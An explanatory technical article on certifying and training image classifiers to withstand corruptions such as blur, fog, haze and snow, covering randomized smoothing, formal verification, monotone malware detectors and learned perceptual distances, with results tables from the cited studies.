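The backward certificate covers every original within the radius, provided that rounding does not change the votes, so we do not need to reconstruct the original. This matters because many different originals can produce the same stored file. For example, a blur with a radius of 2 pixels reduces the contrast of one-pixel stripes to less than a hundred-millionth of its original value, far below one grey level in an 8-bit image.

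The noise distribution that works best in one direction works worst in the other. Li and colleagues compare the forward radii of several noise distributions with equal variance, assuming the same p for each. The backward radii in this table follow from the same kind of worst-case argument as above. All values are for p = 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Noise | Forward radius | Backward radius |
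|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| Folded Gaussian (the absolute value of Gaussian noise) | 2.13 | 1.01 |
| Uniform, from 0 to a maximum | 1.56 | 1.56 |

Uniform noise gives equal radii in both directions because shifting its range by α either way replaces the same share of the votes. In Li and colleagues' experiments on blur, exponential noise had the highest average certified radius on all three datasets, but they measured radii only in the forward direction. Someone who receives blurred photographs and cares about the originals might do better with uniform noise.

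### How much blur can TSS certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate that covers the whole budget. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 images from each of three datasets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They estimated p from 100,000 random blurs per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of overestimating it. The table also gives accuracy under attacks that search for the most harmful amount of blur.

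| Dataset | Budget (α) | Certified accuracy | TSS under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |

These are heavy blurs, with radii of 6, 4 and 6 pixels. The certified accuracies are only slightly below the accuracies under attack, so they underestimate the true robust accuracy by very little.

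Certifying robustness this way reduces accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, TSS with noise averaging 10 labelled 59.2% of clean images correctly, against 74.4% for an ordinary network. Halving the noise from 10 raised clean accuracy to 63.4%, but certified accuracy at α = 36 fell to zero. Doubling the noise from 10 lowered clean accuracy to 53.2% and certified accuracy to 48.4%.

A backward guarantee would require more noise. With noise averaging 10, the backward radius is at most 6.9, so no blurred photograph's certificate could cover an original 36 units sharper. Covering that original with exponential noise would require an average of at least 52, well beyond the range Li and colleagues report for ImageNet.

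They also measured TSS's average accuracy, which is not a certificate, on the standard corruption benchmarks at severity 5. The networks were trained on a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and sideways shifts. On CIFAR-10-C, TSS scored 67.4%, compared with 65.6% for AugMix and 53.9% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet-C, it scored 21.9%, compared with 25.7% for AugMix and 18.3% for an ordinary network.

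### Does the method work for fog?

The proof also works for the fog equation if the scene's depth and the fog's brightness are known and fixed. Fog densities then add as amounts of blur do, so both formulas apply with β in place of α. Suppose the random fog has an average density of 0.01 per metre and p = 0.95. The forward certificate covers densities up to 0.023, enough to reduce visibility in otherwise clear air to 130 metres. The backward certificate covers densities only up to 0.0064, which corresponds to a visibility of about 470 metres. If software estimates the depth, the proof would also have to allow for errors in the estimates.

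ImageNet-C's fog also fits if the cloud pattern is fixed and the brightest pixel stays at 1, because the values of log(1 + c) then add when fog is applied repeatedly. With λ = 1 and p = 0.95, the forward certificate covers fog up to c = 9, three times the benchmark's maximum for ImageNet images. The backward certificate covers fog only up to c = 0.9, which is below the benchmark's lightest setting of 1.5.

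Random patterns are much harder to certify. Li and colleagues' recipe for a new transformation starts by listing all the parameters that determine the output, which must include the pattern itself. Fog whose pattern varies is not closed under composition, so it is not resolvable. For such cases, the recipe smooths over the parameters that do compose, tests many sample values of the others, and bounds the error between samples. This works for rotation, which has one angle. But if a cloud pattern had 20 adjustable numbers, testing every combination of ten values for each would take 10²⁰ samples. Benchmark snow has the same problem because its flakes also have random positions.

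Li and colleagues have in effect already certified robustness to a special case, haze of uniform thickness. White haze that leaves a share t of the contrast turns a pixel x into tx + (1 − t), which reduces contrast and increases brightness. Their certificate for contrast and brightness covers every change of the form (1 + c)x + b with c and b between −0.4 and 0.4, which includes all such haze with t of at least 0.6. Certified accuracy over this full set of changes was 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on ImageNet.

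Because contrast and brightness can change in either direction, the same set also includes the removal of haze. It covers up to 0.51 of added haze and 0.34 of removed haze, measured as density times distance. This two-way set gives some protection at deployment that a set containing only added haze would not.

### Checking a whole interval of settings

Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic to prove that no setting in a given range changes the label, instead of relying on random votes. *DeepCert* (2021) does this for haze, contrast and blur on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. Its haze formula is x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze. This is the fog equation with the same transmission, 1 − ε, at every pixel.

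A verifier should account for the fact that one setting controls all the pixels. Suppose white haze with ε between 0 and 0.4 covers a two-pixel picture with values (0.2, 0.6), and a classifier answers "pedestrian" if the second pixel exceeds the first by at least 0.1. The first pixel can range from 0.2 to 0.52 and the second from 0.6 to 0.76. A verifier that treated these ranges as independent would have to allow for a difference as small as 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the proof would fail. But the two pixels change together, and their difference is 0.4(1 − ε), which never falls below 0.24. Adding a layer to the front of the network that computes both pixels from ε preserves this connection.

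Verification over an interval never combines two corruptions, so it doesn't need the triangle inequality or closure under composition. It doesn't need symmetry either, because the range of ε can start at zero. For haze of known colour, we can also verify the backward ball. The possible originals of a hazy picture z are C − u(C − z), where u = 1/(1 − ε), so an added layer can compute them from u. The same verifier then checks a range of u that starts at 1. Unlike the smoothing certificate, this certificate has no built-in disadvantage in the backward direction.

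Li and colleagues ran two earlier verifiers on CIFAR-10 with contrast and brightness changes of up to 30%, and neither certified a single image. Recent methods do better for blur. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) covers camera shake, box blur and sharpening. Their method makes the kernel, the grid of weights used to average neighbouring pixels, depend linearly on the strength of the effect, so an added linear layer can represent the whole range of strengths. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the method splits the range and checks each part separately. They verified robustness on several standard benchmarks where the method they compared against could not certify anything.

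A proof covers only the kernels in the chosen family. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) introduces VeriDou, which allows a continuous range of kernels and can add independent noise to each pixel. In the supplement, Duong (2026) reports between 135 and 161 cases in which VeriDou found a change that made the network fail, including at angles between those the restricted kernels cover. A network certified against blur at a few fixed angles may therefore still fail at an angle in between. In one comparison, adding pixel noise raised the number of these cases from 142 to 171.

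A single linear layer cannot represent fog that thickens with distance, because transmission follows a different exponential curve at each depth. In *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, the sensor manufacturer's blur formula is similarly too nonlinear for current verifiers, so the study trains a small network to imitate the formula and verifies it together with the detector. The blur has four parameters: horizontal offset, vertical offset, spread and target intensity. The proof covers the imitation rather than the formula, but the study judges the difference negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

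#### Another meaning of "asymmetric robustness"

Li, Ji and colleagues use "asymmetric robustness" in a different sense in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*. Their method, Amoeba, finds separate limits for how far each pixel can rise and how far it can fall before the proof fails. In their example, a classifier with one input between 0 and 1 changes its answer at 0.5. Around the input 0.3, a symmetric certificate covers 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one covers 0 to 0.5.

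The asymmetry here comes from the position of the classifier's decision boundary. Every change in the certified region can be undone, unlike a change caused by snow. An asymmetric region could still help with corruptions that only brighten an image, because a certificate for those doesn't need to cover darkening.

### When one direction helps the defender

The one-way nature of a corruption has mostly been an obstacle so far, but in malware detection it can make an unlimited guarantee possible. Detectors often work from a list of features, such as which library functions a program imports. Attackers can easily add harmless imports to a malicious program, but removing imports that the program uses may break it.

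Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, use a monotone classifier, which satisfies

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′),

where f is 1 for malware and 0 for a harmless program. If f(x) = 1, every program made by adding features to x also has f = 1. The certificate therefore covers the whole forward ball at any budget. With a metric such as L2, only a classifier that gives every input the same label could be robust at every budget.

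The guarantee protects only one label in each direction. Adding features can change a "harmless" verdict to "malware", but attackers have little reason to want that. In the backward direction, the guarantee protects the "harmless" label. If a program gets that verdict, so would every program that could be turned into it by adding features.

This works only if the features are one-way. Incer and colleagues kept 8 of 13 feature categories, dropping those that attackers could change freely, such as network addresses. A digital signature is one-way in the opposite direction, since an attacker can easily remove one but would struggle to get malware signed by a trusted company. In tests on more than a million programs, the monotone classifier detected 62% of malware with a false alarm rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features,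 because a monotone detector cannot use signs that a program is harmless.

Microsoft, which credits Incer and colleagues with the proposal, also explains that evading such a model would require an attacker to remove malicious features.

Newer designs reduce this drawback. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a malware detector for Android apps. It turns each feature into a list of numbers, takes the largest value in each position across all the features, and combines these maxima using only non-negative weights. Adding a feature cannot lower any maximum, so it cannot lower the malware score.

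Herzog and colleagues tested five attacks that insert up to 100 pieces of harmless code into each app. None of the attacks evaded any monotone detector, while the strongest evaded all but one of the other detectors at least 95% of the time. They measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. Making MalSets monotone lowered its F1 by 20%, from 48.1 to 38.4, while the same restriction lowered the F1 of a detector built from decision trees by 37%. The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove malicious features.

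*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust malware detector can be written as a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. For example, the robust detector's own output can serve as the only feature. An attacker cannot lower it from 1 (malware) to 0 (benign), and a classifier that repeats it is monotone. It is harder to learn useful features that an attacker cannot lower, and the paper attempts this by training the processing step and the monotone classifier together.

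Fog and snow are harder to defend against than added code because they cover the evidence, whereas added code leaves the malicious code in place. The "pedestrian" classifier from earlier sections is already monotone in brightness, so white fog can change its answer from "pedestrian" to "empty road" but never back. To protect "pedestrian" against unlimited saturating snow, a classifier would have to give that label to every picture the snow could produce, including a completely white one. It would then raise a false alarm whenever snow turned an empty road completely white.

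## Can a distance be learned that puts corrupted images close to their originals?

The certificates for fog and blur start from a formula for the corruption. When there is no formula, or when one measure has to cover many corruptions, researchers can try to learn the measure from examples. A good measure would put a foggy picture of a ship close to the clear original, and a picture with the ship painted out far from it. Four kinds of learned measure approximate this in different ways, but severe fog and snow remain difficult for all of them.

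### Four kinds of learned measure

LPIPS compares two images by the L2 distance between their features in a neural network. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the network is trained only to classify images, not to measure their similarity.

Leghettas and Püschel (2024), in *Learning Bregman Divergences with Application to Robustness*, train a measure specifically to treat corrupted images as close. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function h, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. If we draw the flat plane that touches the graph at x, the divergence of x′ from x is the height of the graph above that plane at x′:

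D(x′‖x) = h(x′) − h(x) − ⟨∇h(x), x′ − x⟩.

Here ∇h(x) is the slope of h at x, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in a and b. If h(x) = ½‖x‖², the divergence is half the squared L2 distance. For lists of probabilities, h(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ x′ᵢ log(x′ᵢ/xᵢ).

Leghettas and Püschel use a neural network for h and restrict its weights and activation functions so that its output is always convex. For each clean image x, they take one corrupted version τ(x) and 63 noisy copies x̃ᵢ, which are usually closer to x in L2 distance than τ(x) is. They then minimise

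−log [ e^(−D(τ(x)‖x)) / ( e^(−D(τ(x)‖x)) + Σᵢ e^(−D(x̃ᵢ‖x)) ) ].

This contrastive loss is small when the corrupted image has a much lower divergence than the noisy copies. With two noisy copies, for example, the loss is 1.10 if all three images have a divergence of 1. It falls to 0.24 if training raises the divergence of the noisy copies to 3 while the corrupted image stays at 1. The method needs no class labels.

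Projected Displacement, the measure that Muthukumar and colleagues propose, does use labels. It scores a change δ by how far it moves an image x towards images of other classes. An unsafe direction at x is a direction u, of length 1, in which a large enough step changes the true label. The score is

d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance δ moves along u, and g(x, u) is the distance to the point where the label changes. Nobody knows the true label of every possible image, so in practice each unsafe direction points from x to a training image of another class, and g is half the distance to that image. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 images per class, which gives 49,950 directions on ImageNet.

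Suppose x = (0.2, 0.2), and the only training image from another class is p = (0.6, 0.2). The change δ = (0.2, 0) goes halfway to p and scores 1, while −δ moves away from p and scores 0. The score also depends on the starting image, because the same δ applied to (0.4, 0.2) lands on p and scores 2.

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter learn the perturbation set directly, without a distance between images. Their generator g takes an image x and a list of numbers z, called a code, and returns an altered image. The perturbation set is

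U(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The generator is trained on pairs of clean and corrupted images. A second network turns each pair into a code, and the generator learns to rebuild the corrupted image from that code and the clean image. A penalty keeps the codes close to those expected from the clean image alone, so that a ball of moderate size contains most of them.

Wong and Kolter judge such a set partly by the necessary subset property. The set U(x) has this property for a pair (x, x̃), with error η, if it contains an image within η of the real corrupted image x̃. They prove that training the generator well enough makes η small. But the property only prevents the set from being too small, since a set containing every possible image would satisfy it with η = 0. Another property, sufficient likelihood, requires random codes to produce images close to real corrupted ones.

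*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) also uses a generator, but searches over changes to the parameters of an existing image-to-image network instead of over codes.

### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

LPIPS is symmetric, but a Bregman divergence usually is not. For example, KL divergence is a Bregman divergence, and for the distributions p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), D(p‖q) = 0.51 while D(q‖p) = 0.37. If the ball around c contains every x with D(x‖c) ≤ 0.4, then q is in the ball around p, but p is not in the ball around q.

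This asymmetry has little to do with whether a corruption can be undone. The learned divergence is finite in both directions for every pair of images, and Leghettas and Püschel find that the two values have similar magnitudes. A Bregman divergence is perfectly symmetric only if h is quadratic, in which case it is a squared L2 distance in a stretched pixel space. The learned divergence seems fairly close to this, since doubling the noise in an image multiplies its divergence by 3.6 to 3.8, and a quadratic h would give exactly 4.

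Projected Displacement is much less symmetric, but its asymmetry depends on where the other classes lie. In the two-pixel example, going from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2) scores 1 and going back scores 0, even though the two changes are equally hard to make.

The generator is the only one of the four that learns the direction of a corruption, because its training pairs always run from clean to corrupted. Training it on reversed pairs could teach it to produce plausible originals of a foggy or snowy picture. That would be useful for snow, whose full backward ball consists mostly of images that no camera would produce.

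LPIPS satisfies the triangle inequality, as does a weighted sum of L2 distances over the layers of a network. The squared feature distance satisfies only a relaxed triangle inequality with a factor of 2, which is enough for some certificates.

Every Bregman divergence on images breaks the triangle inequality. From the definition,

D(a‖c) − D(a‖b) − D(b‖c) = ⟨∇h(b) − ∇h(c), a − b⟩.

If b lies on the straight line from c to a, the right-hand side is positive, because the slope of a bowl increases along any straight line. Going through b therefore always gives a smaller total than going directly. In the KL example, going directly from q to p gives 0.51, while going through (0.7, 0.3) gives 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24.

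A relaxed triangle inequality holds if the curvature of h stays between two positive limits, α and L. The standard argument then gives a factor of 2L/α. Leghettas and Püschel compared noisy and low-contrast images at the same L2 distances from their originals. The average divergence was 8,385 for the noisy images and 3.8 for the low-contrast ones. L must therefore be at least 2,200 times α, which makes the factor at least 4,400, too large for a useful certificate.

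Projected Displacement also violates the triangle inequality. With x and p as before, going directly from x to (0.4, 0.6) scores 1. Going through (0.2, 0.4) scores 0 for the first step, which is at right angles to the unsafe direction, and 0.4 for the second, for a total of 0.4.

The generator comes with no guarantee either, because applying it twice may produce an image that applying it once cannot, whatever the code. A code of zero does not necessarily return the original image, so x may lie outside U(x).

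### What does each ball contain?

Leghettas and Püschel define the Bregman ball around a clean image x as all x′ with D(x′‖x) ≤ ε. They put the clean image second because a Bregman divergence is always convex in its first argument but not necessarily in its second. The ball is therefore convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If it contains two foggy versions of a photograph with different cloud patterns, it also contains their average, which the benchmark's fog code usually cannot produce.

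The ball for contrast is long in the direction of lower contrast and very thin in the direction of noise. On average, noise with one fortieth of the L2 size of a severe contrast change had four times the divergence of that change. Three general-purpose image encoders, Dino, Unicom and MoCo, placed the images with this faint noise closer to the originals than the images with the contrast change.

The ball for Projected Displacement is also convex, but it is unbounded in many directions. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The 49,950 unsafe directions span at most 49,950 dimensions, so at least 100,578 independent directions score zero, and only the limits on pixel values restrict changes along them. Random noise also scores low because it is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. But a harmful change can score low too, if none of the chosen training images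 lies in its direction.

Muthukumar and colleagues compared their measure with DreamSim, a perceptual distance fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. They tested 150 combinations of corruption and severity on 5,000 ImageNet photographs each. With a suitable threshold, either measure can accept most corruptions and still exclude changes that turn one class into another. L∞ distance has no such threshold. These are the scores for one photograph of a lionfish, with the corruptions at severity 5:

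| Change | L∞ | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an image of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Frost | 0.58 | 2.31 | 0.44 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Muthukumar and colleagues treat scores above 1 for Projected Displacement and above 0.25 for DreamSim as high. Severe fog and snow exceed both thresholds, so they are outside the ball. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that severe weather removes most of the signal in an image. Fog and snow also make the whole image paler, which probably moves it towards pale training images of other classes.

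LPIPS balls are not convex, and their contents depend on a neural network. Muthukumar and colleagues object that every neural perceptual distance is itself vulnerable to adversarial attack. An attacker may be able to find a visibly different picture whose features nearly match the original's, and the ball would then wrongly include it. The ball would also exclude a harmless picture if an invisible change greatly altered its features.

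Laidlaw and colleagues found some evidence that the problem is not severe in practice. They briefly showed people an original and an attacked image, one after the other, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". Two of the attacks searched the LPIPS ball directly, but they were designed to fool a classifier. An attack designed to make the largest visible change within the ball might weaken the correlation more.

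### How can an attack search the ball?

Adversarial training needs a quick way to find harmful images inside the ball. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a gradient step and projects the result back into the ball. ImageNet-UA uses the same method to search over its corruption settings.

For a Bregman divergence, Leghettas and Püschel adapt mirror descent, which has four steps:

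1. Convert the image x to its slope, ∇h(x).
2. Change the slope in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
3. Convert the new slope back into an image.
4. If the image is outside the ball, project it back.

For h(x) = ½‖x‖², the slope of h at an image is the image itself, and the method reduces to ordinary projected gradient descent. For other choices of h, the image moves further in directions where h curves little, so that changes add little to the divergence.

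Step 3 requires the inverse of ∇h, which a second network approximates. For step 4, the method searches along the straight line from the attacked image to x until it finds a point in the ball. That point may not be the closest one, but the search is fast enough to use in training. Training with this method takes about twice as long as standard adversarial training.

Projection is easier for Projected Displacement than for LPIPS. Halving a change halves its score, so an attacker can shrink δ until it fits the budget, or shrink the code if the attack uses a generator. LPIPS has no such shortcut, so Laidlaw and colleagues either approximate the projection or subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective when the image leaves the ball.

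### What did training achieve?

Leghettas and Püschel trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different measures and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. Kireev and colleagues developed RLAT, a faster approximation to LPIPS training.

| Training | Clean | Contrast | Fog | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 78.1% | 88.7% | 78.9% |
| L2 | 93.5% | 63.9% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
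| RLAT | 93.3% | 62.9% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
| Bregman, learned from fog | 94.6% | 83.8% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Bregman, learned from zoom blur | 95.2% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 79.6% |
| Bregman, learned from human judgements | 93.6% | 77.7% | 88.0% | 87.1% |

The best Bregman results are about 27 points above RLAT on contrast and 13 points above L2 training on fog. These gains look large partly because L2 training and RLAT both do worse than standard training on these two corruptions. The gains over standard training are 12 points on contrast and 2 on fog.

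The divergences learned from fog and zoom blur were also trained on corruptions from the benchmark itself, which gives them an advantage. The last row is a fairer test because its divergence is learned from BAPPS, a collection of distorted images for which people chose which of two distortions looked more like the original. With this divergence, accuracy on contrast and fog is about the same as with standard training, but accuracy on zoom blur is 8 points higher.

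Even when a learned divergence puts corrupted images close to their originals, training with it may not teach a classifier to label them correctly. Training with the divergence learned from zoom blur gave the best result on contrast but hardly improved accuracy on zoom blur. Leghettas and Püschel also learned a divergence for snow, but training with it did not improve on earlier methods. They attribute such failures to the small size of the network they used for h.

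Perceptual training works better against adversarial attacks than against fog and contrast. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with LPIPS and tested it against L2, L∞, warping, recolouring and JPEG attacks, none of which were used in its training. The network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training. But its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after standard training, and an attack that searched the LPIPS ball directly lowered its accuracy to 2.4%.

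Muthukumar and colleagues used Projected Displacement to test existing networks, not to train new ones. They took six networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, and attacked them with an L∞ budget of 16/255. They then shrank each change until its Projected Displacement was also at most 16/255. Accuracy rose for all six networks. The best network went from 25% to 32%, and XCiT-L12 went from 4% to 17%, which moved it from last place to fifth. The attack searched using only the L∞ limit, so an attack designed for both limits might lower these accuracies. The limit of 16/255 is far below 1, the score at which Muthukumar and colleagues start to count a corruption as high-threat.

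Wong and Kolter trained their generator on twelve blur, weather and digital corruptions from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The average error in the necessary subset property was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, or 18 grey levels out of 255. They then used the generator to train classifiers, and tested them on three corruptions they had held out and on the most harmful codes an attack could find:

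| Training | Held-out corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 82.9% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| The twelve corruptions themselves | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the generator | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst images from the generator | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on random images from the generator worked better than training on the corrupted images it had learned from, probably because the generated images are more varied. Searching for the worst generated images hardly changed accuracy on the held-out corruptions but considerably improved worst-case accuracy at the larger budget. The worst-case tests favour the two methods that train on generated images, since the same generator also produced the attacks. Even the larger budget excludes the codes of about a quarter of the real corrupted images.

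The method also works with photographs of real changes in lighting. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and then used the generator to train a network that labels materials. At the largest budget, the network's worst-case accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs. Matched photographs in clear and bad weather could be used to train a generator for real fog or snow the same way.

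### Would a perfect distance already be a classifier?

Suppose a distance never put two images with different labels within 1 of each other. We could then classify a new photograph by copying the label of any labelled photograph within 1 of it. With enough labelled photographs to cover every case, this would never make a mistake. Such a distance would therefore already solve classification, so it seems circular to look for one in order to build a better classifier.

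The exact version of Projected Displacement illustrates the objection. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that it assigns a score above 1 to any change that turns an image into one with a different true label, so a perfect classifier is robust at a budget of 1. But calculating the exact score requires the true label of every possible image, and anyone who had those labels would not need a classifier.

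One reply is that comparing an image with an altered version of itself can be much easier than recognising what the image shows. The fog formula measures density without information about ships or pedestrians, and the learned Bregman divergence needs no class labels. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the features of an untrained network matched people's judgements better than L2 distance did.

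It also helps that the distance is needed only for training and testing, when we know the labels of the original images. The practical version of Projected Displacement therefore uses labelled training images. Even an imperfect distance can still produce useful training examples.

But no distance can put every corrupted image close to its original and also keep different classes far apart. Snow can turn the left and right arrows from the earlier example into the same white picture, so a distance that keeps the two arrows far apart must also put that picture far from at least one of them.

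Choosing the distance after training can also be too late. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) argues that no single metric captures every change people fail to notice, since these include small shifts and rotations as well as changes to a few pixels. The paper uses an artificial task to show what can go wrong when the metric is uncertain. In a simplified version, each example contains three encrypted copies of its label, each with its own very long key, and under the metric, an attacker can alter only one particular copy.

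A classifier large enough to store all three keys can decrypt the copies and take a majority vote. A smaller classifier that can store only one key can also be robust if its designer knows the metric before training, because it can store the key to a copy the attacker cannot alter. But if the attacker chooses the metric after training, they can choose one that allows changes to that copy. Döttling and colleagues prove a general version of this result under standard cryptographic assumptions. It shows that a small classifier trained for one distance cannot always be made robust to another without retraining. It does not show that image classifiers have the same weakness, because photographs are not encrypted labels.
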